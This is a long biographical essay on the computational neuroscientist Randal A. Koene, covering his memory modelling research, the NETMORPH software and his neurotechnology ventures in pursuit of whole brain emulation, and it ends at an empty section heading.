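# Randal A. Koene: from computational neuroscience to the Carboncopies Foundation

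## How Koene came to mind uploading

Randal A. Koene is a Dutch computational neuroscientist and neuroengineer who has spent his career working toward whole brain emulation: reproducing the function of a particular brain in another medium, usually a computer, by measuring the brain's parts and modelling them. He earned a doctorate on memory at McGill University in Montreal, modelled brain circuits at Boston University, ran a neuroengineering department in Spain, worked for young technology companies in California, and in 2010 co-founded Carboncopies, a non-profit organisation that promotes whole brain emulation. Koene is one of the few people who chose degrees and jobs in order to make it possible to copy a mind into a machine, an idea novelists and philosophers have written about for decades. His career therefore gives some idea of what universities, companies and donors would and would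 not support. Most of the early story comes from interviews Koene gave some twenty or thirty years later.

### What the terms mean

At a conference in San Francisco in February 2014, Koene told the audience to think of emulation "in the same sense as emulating a Macintosh on a PC", according to Popular Science's *The Neuroscientist Who Wants To Upload Humanity To A Computer*. A Macintosh emulator is a program that runs on a PC and carries out, step by step, what the Macintosh's processor and memory would have done, so software written for the Macintosh runs unchanged without Macintosh hardware. In Koene's comparison, the brain is the Macintosh, the mind is the software, and the PC is whatever machine takes over the brain's work.

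The comparison depends on a distinction between emulation and simulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) define formally in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes by a rule f, given inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the system produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A table of a calculator's answers would simulate the calculator, while a program that went through the calculator's own steps would emulate it. A model of a real brain probably cannot meet the strict definition, because the brain is likely to have chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom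 therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error stay below the brain's own noise.

That leaves open how much of the brain a copy has to include. Koene says it depends on what one would accept as satisfactory. In Muehlhauser's 2014 interview, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he pointed to digital audio, which captures what listeners care about without infinite precision. He added that anyone who insisted on a copy accurate to the atom would also have to deny that a PC can emulate a Mac. The reply is fair, but the analogy makes the job look easier than it is. Apple's engineers designed the Macintosh and knew how its processor was supposed to behave, but nobody has a comparable specification for the brain. An emulator's builders would have to work out what each piece does from its input and output signals, a task engineers call system identification. Koene told Muehlhauser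 that the Oxford report had failed to address it.

Mind uploading is the popular name for moving a person's mind to a computer by this route. According to How We Get To Next's *Would You Like to Be Uploaded to a Computer When You Die?*, Koene winces at the phrase because it suggests a digital self travelling from one place to another and ending up on a disk. In a lecture in Vermont, Koene (2006) also distinguished uploading from emulation, listing three projects in order of increasing difficulty: neural prostheses, whole brain emulation and mind uploading. A neural prosthesis, such as the cochlear implant that about 100,000 patients had received by then, takes over the function of a damaged part of the nervous system. In this scheme, emulation is achieved when prostheses have gradually taken over every region of the brain, and uploading is harder still.

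Koene prefers to call the goal a substrate-independent mind, meaning a mind that could run on more than one kind of physical hardware, including the biological brain. He told Vice that he meant a new instance of a specific human mind, not an artificial intelligence built from scratch. Emulation is the method that would produce such a mind if it worked.

### Brookhaven and *The City and the Stars*

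Koene's father was a particle physicist, and the family moved for his work. According to a 2012 profile in the East Bay Express, Koene was born in the Netherlands in 1971, moved to Long Island at three and to Winnipeg, Canada, at five. On Long Island the family lived inside the secured grounds of Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, among scientists from many countries. According to the profile, Koene learned there that national boundaries do not matter and that odd scientific ideas deserve a hearing. He left at five, so much of this must be an adult's later interpretation of his early childhood. His father is the more likely influence. Koene grew up believing that people could build anything "from the atoms up" if they knew how the atoms were arranged and had tools precise enough to reproduce that arrangement.

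Koene then read Arthur C. Clarke's 1956 novel *The City and the Stars* in the mid-1980s. He told Vice that he was 13 at the time, and Popular Science gives the same age, but the East Bay Express gives his age as 14. The novel is set about a billion years from now, in a city run by a central computer. The computer keeps the citizens' minds in its memory banks, makes bodies for them, and returns the minds to storage when their lives end, so each citizen lives many times.

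A teenager interested in the idea had few other sources. Sandberg and Bostrom begin their history of it with the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts one at a time, and they list Clarke's work among the early fictional treatments. The first attempt at careful technical analysis that they identify is a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle on mapping the brain's connections with electron microscopes and image-analysis software. Koene had settled on the aim some years before anyone published a serious estimate of what it would take.

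Koene told the East Bay Express that he took from Clarke's novel "the notion that everything is information", people included. If a person is a pattern, the material that carries it could be replaced, at least in principle. The computer in the novel can dissolve citizens and make them again because it has kept their patterns.

When Vice asked Koene for his main reason for wanting to upload, he named adaptability, for individuals and for the species. Profiles of him usually put the emphasis somewhat differently, presenting uploading as a plan to escape death, and Popular Science states flatly that his goal is immortality. As a boy he was busy exploring and making things (he wrote a four-hundred-page novel as a teenager), and "the most frustrating thing was to run out of time", he told Vice. He blamed his own limits: he thought and worked too slowly, and his mind and body could do only so much.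 He later put a figure on this constraint for How We Get To Next: a neuron can fire at most somewhere between 100 and 1,000 times a second, far more slowly than a transistor can switch. A longer life would help with part of the problem, and a mind that could change the machinery it runs on might deal with the rest.

There is some reason not to accept this account in full. In March 2000 the introduction to MindUploading.org, the website Koene set up, stated that "Mind Uploading is about survival and longevity" and compared it to the rise in average lifespan from 30 years to 75 or 80. In *minduploading.org*, a mailing-list message recommending the site, den Otter (2000) quoted the passage with approval, adding only that uploading was also about superintelligence. Koene may not have written those lines himself, but they date from much closer to the events than the interviews do, and they put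 survival first. Koene probably had both motives from the start and has come to stress the one that sounds less like a personal wish.

### Physics in Amsterdam, neural networks in Delft

Koene studied physics at the University of Amsterdam to pursue this aim. Popular Science reports that he expected to achieve it by finding ways to reconstitute patterns of individual atoms. This takes the idea of Clarke's city literally, by recording where everything in a body is and then putting it all back. The East Bay Express reports that Koene completed a bachelor's degree in physics. The standard biography that Muehlhauser reprinted lists only the later degrees from Delft and McGill, so the evidence for the physics degree comes from the press profiles.

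By the end of his time in Amsterdam, Koene had given up the idea of rebuilding a body atom by atom. He had concluded, as Popular Science puts it, that all he really needed was a digital brain. This made the problem far smaller, because rebuilding a body requires a complete physical record and a machine that can assemble matter to match it. If what matters about a person is how the brain handles information, most of the physical detail can be left out, along with the rest of the body. What remains is to find which parts of the brain's activity carry the information. That is a question for engineers and neuroscientists, so Koene changed subjects.

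Koene enrolled in a master's programme in electrical engineering at Delft University of Technology, specialising in information theory, the mathematics of measuring, storing and transmitting information. He also worked on artificial neural networks, the nearest thing available to the digital brain he wanted. These go back to the 1940s, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a switch that is either active or at rest. A network of such switches, joined by connections of different strengths, can learn associations from examples.

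Koene finished the degree in 1995 with a thesis that the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Randal A. Koene* lists as *Extracting Knowledge in terms of Rules from Trained Neural Networks*. A trained network can give correct answers without containing any statement of what it has learned, because its knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections, which are numbers. Rule extraction tries to turn those numbers into statements a person can read. Suppose an artificial neuron has three inputs, A, B and C, with connection strengths of 3, 2 and 2, and fires when the strengths of its active inputs add up to more than 4.5. A with B gives 5, and so does A with C, but B with C gives only 4, so the rule is "fire if A is present together with B or C". Anyone can find this rule by hand, but the number of combinations grows very quickly in a network with hundreds of neurons in several layers, and a useful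 method has to find a short set of rules that still matches what the network does.

Rule extraction is close to Koene's larger aim, since both use a working network's structure and behaviour to recover what it has learned. But rule extraction seeks an explanation, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation can do without one, because a modeller who knows the state of every component and the local rules by which the components change can run the whole system without understanding why it works. Artificial networks were also a poor substitute for the brain, since they leave out most of the ways in which real neurons interact. Koene then went to McGill for his doctorate, where he could work on biological memory.

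### Joe Strout's discussion group

In 1994, while still at Delft, Koene came across a website called the Mind Uploading Home Page. It belonged to Joe Strout, whom Popular Science describes as an Ohio-born computer buff, an aspiring neuroscientist and a self-described immortalist. A page on the site from October of that year, Strout's *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (1994), describes a scenario named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. A robot surgeon exposes the brain and monitors the outermost cells until its computer can reproduce their activity. It then removes those cells, connects the remaining tissue to the simulation, and repeats the process layer by layer until the skull is empty. Strout called it a neat idea whose complications "boggle the mind".

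The site's motto was that robots would inherit the Earth and that "they shall be Us", but its contents were more sober. A copy of the *Mind Uploading Home Page* that Strout dated 2006 lists pages on proposed procedures, timelines and hardware, on personal identity, on the legal problem of duplicates, and on population and ecology after uploading. In *Get Involved* (1996), Strout announced that he had "tentatively formed" a Mind Uploading Research Group, a loose collection of students, amateurs and professionals. He asked for volunteers to search journals for relevant articles, write image-processing and simulation software, follow advances in scanning and supply real biological data.

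Koene joined Strout's discussion group, which argued about whether anyone could extract the information in a brain and what to call the process if so. In a later exchange on the group's list, in April 2002, one member wrote that the hardware for emulating a person would not exist by 2030, and was not confident that an individually accurate mouse could be emulated by then either. Koch, in *Bulletin on the Status of Mind Uploading*, replied that an existing American supercomputer, ASCI White, could most likely emulate a fruit fly already, that IBM's coming Blue Gene should be enough for a mouse, and that a machine built for the purpose might bring emulation of the human brain within reach. Koch admitted that all of this would fail if neurons turned out to be much more complicated than people thought. The estimates also cover only computing power. Emulating a fly's brain also requires measuring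 it, which the members could not do at their computers.

Popular Science reports that the group's members outlined career goals that would advance mind uploading, and several went off to earn scientific credentials. This decision did the most to shape the career of Koene, who went to McGill. Strout earned an advanced degree in neuroscience and then joined the laboratory of a computational neurobiologist at the Salk Institute in California. Another member, Todd Huffman, later ran a company that developed machines to slice and image brains automatically. Strout recalled that senior neuroscientists would talk about uploading over a beer, but that the topic was too fringe for anyone who needed grants. Members who joined laboratories therefore had to work on something else.

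Koene's website, MindUploading.org, was the official home of the Mind Uploading Research Group and a central repository for a "Whole Brain Emulation research project", according to the site's own description, which den Otter quoted in March 2000. By the time Koene held a post at Boston University, the site's tone had changed. The Lifeboat Foundation describes a site about fitting neural prostheses to individual patients and how larger prostheses could lead to emulation, with an emphasis on neuroscience and computational research. That description leaves out the earlier talk of survival and longevity. Koene had academic colleagues, which gave him good reason to prefer the medical framing, but the 2006 lecture, in which prostheses gradually grow into a whole brain, suggests that he also believed it.

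### Who named whole brain emulation

The biography in Muehlhauser says that Koene proposed the term in 2000. Danaylov (2011), in *Randal Koene*, says that Koene coined it on MindUploading.org, and Carboncopies' *Randal A. Koene*, which copies its text from Wikipedia, says that he "first proposed the term". These are hardly three independent sources, since the biographies repeat one another's phrases about Koene's degrees and posts. They look like versions of a single text that came from Koene or people close to him.

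Popular Science gives a different account, in which the members of Strout's group considered "downloading", "uploading" and "mind transfer" before together settling on "whole brain emulation". Koene has also written in the first person that a small group of early pioneers introduced the field under that name around 2000.

The dates do not quite fit either version. By 18 March 2000, the date of den Otter's message, the phrase was already the name of a project with a website. If Koene proposed it in 2000, he did so in the first eleven weeks of the year, and it caught on at once. In Popular Science's account, the members chose the name before they planned their careers, which would put the choice in the 1990s, since Koene completed his doctorate in 2001. Strout's call for volunteers in July 1996 uses only the term "mind uploading", which is weak evidence that the newer phrase was not yet in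 common use.

Den Otter does not say in the message who coined the phrase. In the Oxford report's appendix on the history of the idea, Sandberg and Bostrom credit Merkle, Moravec and others with particular contributions, but they credit nobody with the phrase, even though Koene took part in the workshop behind the report. The two accounts may both be roughly true, since one member of a mailing list can suggest a name that the others then adopt. My guess is that something like this happened in the late 1990s, but the claim that Koene suggested the name still rests on his own biography.

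## Memory research at McGill and Boston University

Koene completed a doctorate in experimental psychology at McGill in 2001. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the title of his thesis begins *Functional requirements determine relevant ingredients to model*, and the subject to be modelled is the "on-line acquisition" of context-dependent memory. Context-dependent memory is memory of what happened on a particular occasion, such as where one parked this morning. "On-line acquisition" means storing the event as it happens, without the hundreds of repetitions an artificial network gets in training. The title describes a method in which a modeller starts with such requirements, asks which biological details a model needs to meet them, and leaves out the others.

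Anyone who wants to emulate a brain faces the same choice about detail, but with less freedom. A list of requirements covers only the functions people have thought of, while a copy of a particular person would also have to preserve functions nobody has described yet. A model could therefore meet every requirement and still lack something that matters to that person.

### Simplifying a trained network

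At McGill, Koene also returned to the problem of his Delft thesis, how to find out what a trained artificial network has learned. He worked with Yoshio Takane, a specialist in psychological statistics. *Discriminant Component Pruning* (Koene and Takane, 1999) starts from a common trade-off, that a large network is more likely to learn its task but is also more complicated than necessary and harder to interpret. Pruning removes the excess after training.

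Koene and Takane's pruning method worked on what they called summed contributions, the total input that each unit in one layer receives from the layer before. The simplest kind of pruning, by contrast, deletes weak connections one at a time. If Z is a table of the sending layer's activity, with one row for each training example, and W is the table of connection strengths, then the summed contributions are B = ZW.

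Standard linear algebra can split B into components, written B = UDVᵀ. Each component pairs a pattern across the examples with one across the receiving units, and D lists the components' strengths from largest to smallest. To prune the network, one keeps the r strongest components and replaces the connection strengths W with W′ = WVᵣVᵣᵀ, where Vᵣ holds the receiving-unit patterns of the components kept. The new contributions, ZW′, are the closest match to the old ones that r components can give. Finally, one checks the pruned network on new examples and chooses an r at which it still does well.

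Suppose two receiving units get inputs of 1 and 2 in one example, 2 and 4 in a second, and 3 and 6 in a third. The second unit always gets twice as much as the first, so a single component describes all six numbers. If the last pair were 3 and 6.1, there would be a second component, but it would be so small that dropping it would hardly change the network's behaviour.

Koene and Takane reported that their method preserved performance on new examples and made networks easier to interpret. They discussed two possible improvements, which were finding the right number of components more reliably and accounting for the units' nonlinear responses. The nonlinear responses matter because a small error in a unit's total input can have a large effect if the unit is close to switching on. The pruned network reaches nearly the same answers as the original by a different internal rule, so in Sandberg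 and Bostrom's later terms, it simulates the original network but does not emulate it.

### Spiking neurons and virtual rats

After McGill, Koene joined Boston University's Center for Memory and Brain, where he worked with Michael Hasselmo, a neuroscientist who studies how brain chemistry and rhythms affect memory. Hasselmo's home page lists joint papers from 2002 to 2008. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Koene's exact title was research assistant professor in the Computational Neurophysiology Laboratory, though some biographies call him a professor. In American universities, a research assistant professor holds a junior research rank, usually dependent on grants and outside the tenure system.

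Most of the Boston models use integrate-and-fire neurons, which keep the timing of a neuron's spikes and leave out its shape. A typical equation is

C dV/dt = −g_L(V − E_L) − Σ gᵢ(t)(V − Eᵢ)

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls V back toward its resting value, E_L. Each remaining term is a current, from another neuron or from the cell's own chemistry, that pulls V toward a value Eᵢ with a strength gᵢ(t) that rises and falls over a few milliseconds. The neuron adds up, or "integrates", these effects, and when V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V resets.

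Koene, Gorchetchnikov, Cannon and Hasselmo (2003) used such neurons in *Modeling goal-directed spatial navigation in the rat*. The Boston papers model rats, though Popular Science calls the simulated animal a mouse. The model starts from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular location. As the virtual rat explores, the connections between cells that fire one after another grow stronger, so the network forms a map of which places are next to each other.

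To use the map, the rat has to recall old paths without confusing them with what it is learning now. The model separates recall from learning using the theta rhythm, in which the voltage of hippocampal neurons rises and falls about eight times a second. Each cycle favours storage in one half and retrieval in the other. During retrieval, activity spreads back from the goal along known paths in the entorhinal cortex, the region that supplies most of the hippocampus's input. At the same time, a part of the hippocampus called CA3 activates cells for the places next to the rat. Both signals reach another part, CA1, and where they coincide, a cell fires for the next place on the way to the goal.

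*An integrate-and-fire model of prefrontal cortex neuronal activity* (Koene and Hasselmo, 2005) applied a similar idea to decisions. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, contains neurons whose activity changes with the task or goal, and nobody had fully worked out what those changes do. Hasselmo built a simpler companion model the same year. According to ModelDB, an online archive of brain models, activity in that model spreads through the network from reward states and interacts with the animal's current state to select the next action. If a rat has learned that a left turn leads to food, activity spreads from "food" back to "left turn", meets the activity that "at the junction" has set off, and the rat turns left. Koene and Hasselmo's version uses spiking neurons. It showed that brain-like parts could choose actions in roughly the way an agent should according to reinforcement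 learning, the theory of learning from reward. A simulation cannot establish whether the prefrontal cortex works this way.

### Testing rats on new smells

The Boston group also ran an experiment on real rats, prompted by a puzzle about short-term memory. The usual explanation is that neurons representing an item excite one another in a loop, so they keep firing after the item has gone. Such a loop needs strong connections, which develop through experience, so an animal that meets something for the first time has no loop for it yet.

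Recordings from slices of rat brain suggested another way to hold new information in memory. Hasselmo and Stern explain in *Mechanisms underlying working memory for novel information* (2006) that some neurons in the entorhinal cortex can keep firing on their own after stimulation ends, provided the chemical messenger acetylcholine is present. A spike lets calcium into the cell, the calcium turns on a current that raises the voltage, and the higher voltage produces another spike. Stimulation lasting a few hundred milliseconds can start firing that continues for many seconds or even minutes. Without acetylcholine, the neuron stops firing as soon as the stimulation ends. If animals rely on these cells to remember new items, cutting off the acetylcholine should damage memory for new things and spare memory for familiar ones.

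McGaughy, Koene and colleagues (2005) tested this with a delayed non-match to sample task, in which a rat smells a sample, waits, and then responds according to whether a test smell is different. In an early report on the work, Advanced Targeting Systems, which makes the toxin the team used, describes male rats doing ten trials a day with smells drawn from a set of thirty. Each rat trained with no delay until it got at least eight out of ten right on two consecutive days. The team then injected half the rats in the entorhinal cortex with the toxin, which destroys the nerve fibres that deliver acetylcholine there. The other half received the same fluid without the toxin.

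The treated rats did as well as untreated rats with familiar smells, even after delays of 180 minutes, according to Advanced Targeting Systems' *Cholinergic Deafferentation of the Entorhinal Cortex*. They did worse only with new smells. Difficulty alone does not explain this result, because the treated rats also did as well as the untreated ones at remembering long lists of smells, a task that lowered the untreated rats' scores about as much as new smells did.

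The experiment supports a role for acetylcholine more strongly than it supports persistent firing. Hasselmo and Stern report a clear deficit for new smells at delays of 15 minutes, but they concede that at such delays acetylcholine probably also helps by strengthening connections, which preserves the memory after the firing stops. The toxin would disrupt both processes. *Loss of cholinergic input to the entorhinal cortex* (2024) supports the broader finding with a different method. Researchers used a drug to silence the acetylcholine-releasing neurons that project to this region in five young mice. Those mice lost the normal preference for exploring an object that someone had moved, while seven control mice kept it. That study also does not establish what acetylcholine does once it reaches the region.

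### A buffer that drops the oldest item

A neuron that keeps firing can hold one item in memory, but remembering a route or a sequence of events requires several items in the right order and a rule for what to do when memory is full. Koene and Hasselmo proposed such a rule in *First-in-first-out item replacement in a model of short-term memory* (2007). They used the same kind of memory buffer in *Reversed and forward buffering of behavioral spike sequences* (2008), and the figures below come from the 2008 simulation.

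The virtual rat runs along a 160-centimetre track divided into eight 20-centimetre places, and spends 625 milliseconds in each. This pace is too slow for the brain's main way of linking two events, because a connection between two neurons strengthens only if they fire within a few tens of milliseconds of each other. The buffer solves this problem by repeatedly replaying the recent places in quick succession while the rat runs.

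A full buffer might hold four places, A, B, C and D, each represented by four neurons. For part of each 125-millisecond theta cycle, the rhythm raises the voltage of all the buffer's neurons. Those for A reach the threshold first, because they fired first in the last cycle and their voltage has been climbing the longest. Their spikes set off inhibitory neurons, which briefly hold back the rest of the buffer. As the inhibition wears off, B fires, then C, then D. These bursts come 20 to 40 milliseconds apart, or 25 to 50 times a second, which is the gamma rhythm. At 20 milliseconds apart, the sequence takes 60 milliseconds from first spike to last. Each neuron's voltage resets after it fires and starts climbing again, which preserves the order for the next cycle. The theta rhythm then lowers the voltage, the neurons stop replaying, and the buffer can take in something new.

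When the rat enters a fifth place, E, the input arrives in the low part of the cycle but is strong enough to make E's neurons fire anyway. The buffer drops an item only if it is full, which the model detects from two signs: new input has arrived, and neurons have fired at the point in the cycle where the last item of a full buffer would come. With D in that position, both signs are present, so inhibition blocks A when its turn comes. Because a neuron's climb depends on its having just fired, A's neurons do not recover, and the buffer continues with B, C, D and E. If it had held only three places, nothing would have fired in the last position, and E would have joined without displacing anything. In the simulation, the first replacement comes just after 2,500 milliseconds.

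Timing therefore sets the limit of four, because only so many gamma gaps fit into the high part of a theta cycle. Koene and Hasselmo also found that noise made some spikes drop out without changing the order of the rest. If new input arrives at a different point in the cycle, the newest item fires first and the buffer plays the sequence backwards. With the same settings, this reversed buffer holds five items because it has a simpler way of replacing the oldest.

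The reversed buffer helps the Koene and Hasselmo simulation reproduce a pattern that Foster and Wilson recorded in 2006. When a rat paused at the end of a track, its place cells fired in rapid bursts in reverse order, even after its first run along that track. In the simulation, both buffers feed CA3 during the run, and CA3 stores the sequence in both directions. When the rat stops, the theta rhythm ends and the buffers go silent. A signal that Koene and Hasselmo suppose comes from the prefrontal cortex then triggers CA3, which replays the places in reverse order, with a little scrambling at the end that resembles the real recordings.

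They built the model to reproduce this result, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The model can still be tested. If it is right, stopping persistent firing in the entorhinal cortex while a rat runs a new track should prevent the backward replay when the rat stops, even if the firing is normal by then. If the replay still occurred, it would mean the sequence had entered CA3 by another route.

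Later work has cast doubt on persistent firing as a general account of short-term memory. In *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, Fiebig and Lansner (2017) point out that prefrontal neurons fire much more irregularly during a delay than the theory predicts. They propose that very fast changes in connection strength hold the memory instead. They mainly criticize models based on loops of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, whereas Koene's buffer uses single cells elsewhere. But fast changes in connection strength could also store new items, which removes one of the main reasons to think the brain needs a buffer like Koene's.

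The buffer is useful to whole brain emulation as an example of a mechanism described precisely enough to run, but it is far from a copy of any animal's brain. The full 2008 model has 208 excitatory neurons, while a real rat's hippocampus has more than a million neurons. Koene and Hasselmo took the model's properties from many experiments on many animals, and its only memories are of a track they made up. Finding out which routes a particular rat has stored would require measuring that rat's brain, even with a perfect account of how rats store routes. Theodore Berger's group does this kind of measurement on a small scale when it fits a hippocampal prosthesis to recorded signals.

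### Growing neurons in software

While at Boston University, Koene also held a research post at VU University Amsterdam, where he worked on how neurons get their shapes and connections. This work produced NETMORPH, a program that grows networks of neurons in a simulated three-dimensional space. According to the acknowledgments in *NETMORPH* (Koene, Tijms, van Hees and colleagues, 2009), Jaap van Pelt and Arjen van Ooyen led the project, and Koene developed the code with Dutch and European Union research funding.

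NETMORPH simulates the growth cone at the tip of each growing nerve fibre. At every time step, a cone has some probability of lengthening its fibre, splitting in two, or turning. The chance of splitting depends on how many branch points lie between the tip and the cell body, how many tips the whole tree has, and a base rate that falls as the neuron ages. After a split, each new cone gets its own random speed from a bell curve and keeps it until it splits. These rules describe the results of growth but not the chemistry behind it. Users adjust the numbers until the simulated trees have the same statistics as real neurons of the type they are modelling.

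The neurons grow without influencing one another and without chemical signals to steer them. When they have finished growing, the program puts a synapse wherever a piece of one neuron's axon (its output fibre) passes within a set distance of a piece of another's dendrite (an input branch). Van Ooyen's *NETMORPH* page presents this partly as a way to study the open question of whether growing axons need guidance to make the normal pattern of local connections or whether chance encounters are enough.

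Chance encounters between growing neurons can produce surprisingly realistic connections. In *Independently Outgrowing Neurons and Geometry-Based Synapse Formation*, van Ooyen and colleagues (2014) simulated the growth of a network of upper-layer pyramidal neurons, the most common type of excitatory cell in the cortex. The network agreed well with the available measurements of where synapses sit on the branches, how likely two neurons are to connect, how far apart connected neurons are, and how many synapses they share. The shapes of single neurons matched too. In *A Morpho-Density Approach to Estimating Neural Connectivity*, McAssey and colleagues (2014) used NETMORPH to grow 100,000 rat neurons over 18 simulated days and judged that the program's neurons corresponded "very closely" to real ones in their statistics. They added that the settings were uncertain because they came from a limited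 number of real cells. Van Pelt and van Ooyen co-wrote both papers, so these are checks by the program's developers more than independent tests.

A statistical match is also insufficient for emulation, which has to reproduce a particular brain. NETMORPH generates plausible rat neurons, not copies of real ones. If a particular memory depends on which cells connect to which, a network with the right averages but different connections would not contain it. The program may be more useful to emulation as a source of test cases, because every synapse in a NETMORPH network is known, whereas nobody knows the complete set of connections in real tissue in advance. Van Pelt and van Ooyen have used such networks to check methods that estimate connections from the density of axons and dendrites, comparing each estimate with the network's actual connections.

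## Neurotechnology posts in Spain and California

Koene left Boston University in 2008 to run a new department of neuroengineering in Spain. Emulating a particular brain would require instruments that could record from it in far more detail than existing ones. Over the next nine years he looked for an organisation that would build them, first at a research institute and then among Californian start-ups and their wealthy backers.

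### Fatronik-Tecnalia, 2008 to 2010

The Fatronik-Tecnalia Institute was the third largest private research organisation in Europe, according to Carboncopies. Koene has written that he went there to recruit staff internationally and develop new kinds of neural interface, which are devices that record from neurons, stimulate them, or both.

The papers from these years are about more modest projects. CSAuthors, a database of computer-science publications, lists four besides the one on NETMORPH. One is about bodily signs of emotion in healthy people and in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Someone with advanced ALS may be unable to speak or smile, and a brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands, usually conveys only choices or words. If it could also detect emotion, it would restore more of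 ordinary conversation. Two other papers are about memory lapses in old age and "scaffolding", or outside support for failing mental abilities. The last, from 2010, is about using prediction and planning to pursue a moving target, whereas the virtual rats in Boston only had to find stationary goals. A robot that always steers toward its target's current position will trail behind it, so it has to predict where the target will be and go there.

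An institute could justify all of this work to patients' groups or industrial partners, but none of the four titles mentions the new interfaces Koene had hoped to build.

Koene has given two reasons for leaving Tecnalia. He told Popular Science that he stopped liking the job once he realised that his employers "weren't into taking any risks" and had little interest in emulation. Elsewhere he has written that the financial crisis changed what the job offered. Both could easily be true, since the crisis began within months of his arrival and a research institute short of money is likely to drop its most speculative projects first. But the remark to Popular Science suggests that the institute might not have backed emulation even in good years. Tecnalia's managers might give a different account.

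At some point Koene also started the Neural Engineering Corporation, a neural-interface company in Massachusetts. The biography in Muehlhauser calls him the founder and mentions no product, while Carboncopies calls him a co-founder.

### Halcyon Molecular, 2010 to 2012

In 2010 Koene moved to Silicon Valley to become head of analysis at Halcyon Molecular, a company that was trying to read DNA cheaply. Koene says Halcyon planned to use money from sequencing to fund work on nanotechnology, robotics and brain emulation. Popular Science reports that Halcyon's leaders supported emulation and assured him he would have time for it.

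William and Michael Andregg, brothers who had dropped out of college, founded the company in 2008. According to Hodgkinson (2011) in *Silicon Valley*, William conceived the plan in a bookshop in 2001, when he realised that a normal lifespan was too short for everything he wanted to do. He decided to solve the problems of biology first, starting with DNA. Koene describes a very similar frustration in his boyhood, so it is easy to see why the company appealed to him.

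Older methods of sequencing cut a genome into 10 to 20 million short pieces and work out how they fit together, which is hard because many of the pieces look alike. The Andreggs wanted to use only thousands of long pieces and read each one under an electron microscope. For this they built a device called a threader, which stretched single strands of DNA and positioned them on a surface. According to the Foresight Institute's *Precise mechanical manipulation of individual long DNA molecules*, researchers using the technique knew exactly where the backbone of the molecule lay, so an image showing the positions of the bases (the "letters" of DNA) could reveal their order.

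Founders Fund, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel's venture-capital firm, invested $500,000 in Halcyon in 2008. By May 2010 Halcyon had raised $5.3 million and taken a large laboratory in Redwood City, where about 50 people worked. It raised another $20.5 million in August, which Hodgkinson credits to Elon Musk. Sequencing a human genome cost about $10,000 at the time, and the brothers expected to do it for about $100 within several years.

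A year after Hodgkinson's article, Halcyon had shut down. Early in 2012 a British rival, Oxford Nanopore, had unveiled a portable sequencer that decoded samples for $900, while Halcyon's microscope method "had yet to deliver", according to Fierce Biotech's *Genomics startup Halcyon Molecular tanks*. Schubarth reported in *Halcyon Molecular Runs Out of Cash, Shuts Down Quietly* that the company had looked for another line of business but ran out of money. FDAnews reported the shutdown on 21 August in *Halcyon Molecular Shutdown Reported* (2012). Fierce Biotech and Schubarth both relied on a story by the technology site GigaOm, which cited unnamed sources.

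Koene does seem to have had time for emulation. CSAuthors lists a 2011 paper by him on "open sourcing the brain" and a 2012 paper on system identification in neural circuits, and none on DNA. But Halcyon, which was in the crowded DNA sequencing market, never made the money that was supposed to pay for larger emulation projects.

### NeuraLink Co. and the "cyborcell"

By the autumn of 2012, Koene was running his next company, NeuraLink Co., a for-profit start-up in San Francisco, with a handful of scientists and engineers. They were designing what they called cyborcells, which East Bay Express describes as tiny wireless probes that would run on infrared light and might one day fit inside blood vessels. Thousands or even millions of them would record neural activity throughout the brain.

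Ordinary electrodes need wires, which limit how many a surgeon can implant, and inserting them damages tissue. Infrared light passes through tissue better than visible light, so it could supply power without wires or batteries. In *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York*, Koene describes a design in which each probe carries an integrated circuit and uses infrared for power and to send out data. The probes would work alongside other specialised devices, in a hierarchy or a "cloud".

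The difficulty was the size of the probes. Koene illustrated the idea with a picture comparing a brain to a vial of 100 billion cyborcells, roughly one for each neuron. If each probe were a cube 8 micrometres wide, about the width of a red blood cell, 100 billion of them would fill about 50 cubic centimetres, around 4 percent of the volume of a brain. But in March 2014 the best-known real design, the "neural dust" that engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, were developing, was 126 micrometres across, according to Muehlhauser. A hundred billion cubes that wide would fill about 200 litres, and none would fit through a capillary. The Berkeley engineers planned to use a far more realistic number of probes, in the thousands.

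In 2012 NeuraLink Co. was still designing experiments to test the features it wanted, and it needed someone to build a prototype. Dmitry Itskov, a Russian internet entrepreneur, had given it some money, though Koene would not say how much. Koene expected the whole probe project to cost several million dollars, and he guessed that all research aimed at uploading received about $1 million a year.

Koene was still chief executive of NeuraLink Co. in March 2014, when Muehlhauser asked him which projects deserved funding. He first named a shared platform for wireless probes, which he suggested basing on prototypes at Berkeley and MIT. The company had probably not produced a working probe, since Koene would very likely have mentioned a cyborcell if he had one.

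Other groups have since built parts of the idea. A wireless implant called MOTE, which transmits data as light, recorded spikes in mice for more than a year, according to Popular Science's *This brain implant is smaller than a grain of rice*. The MIT paper *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation* (2025) reports that light-powered devices smaller than a cell reached the brains of mice through the bloodstream, attached to immune cells that travel to inflamed tissue. That work makes delivery through the blood seem much more plausible than it did in 2012. However, the devices stimulate neurons instead of recording from them, and they go to inflamed tissue, whereas Koene wanted probes throughout a healthy brain.

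### The name "Neuralink"

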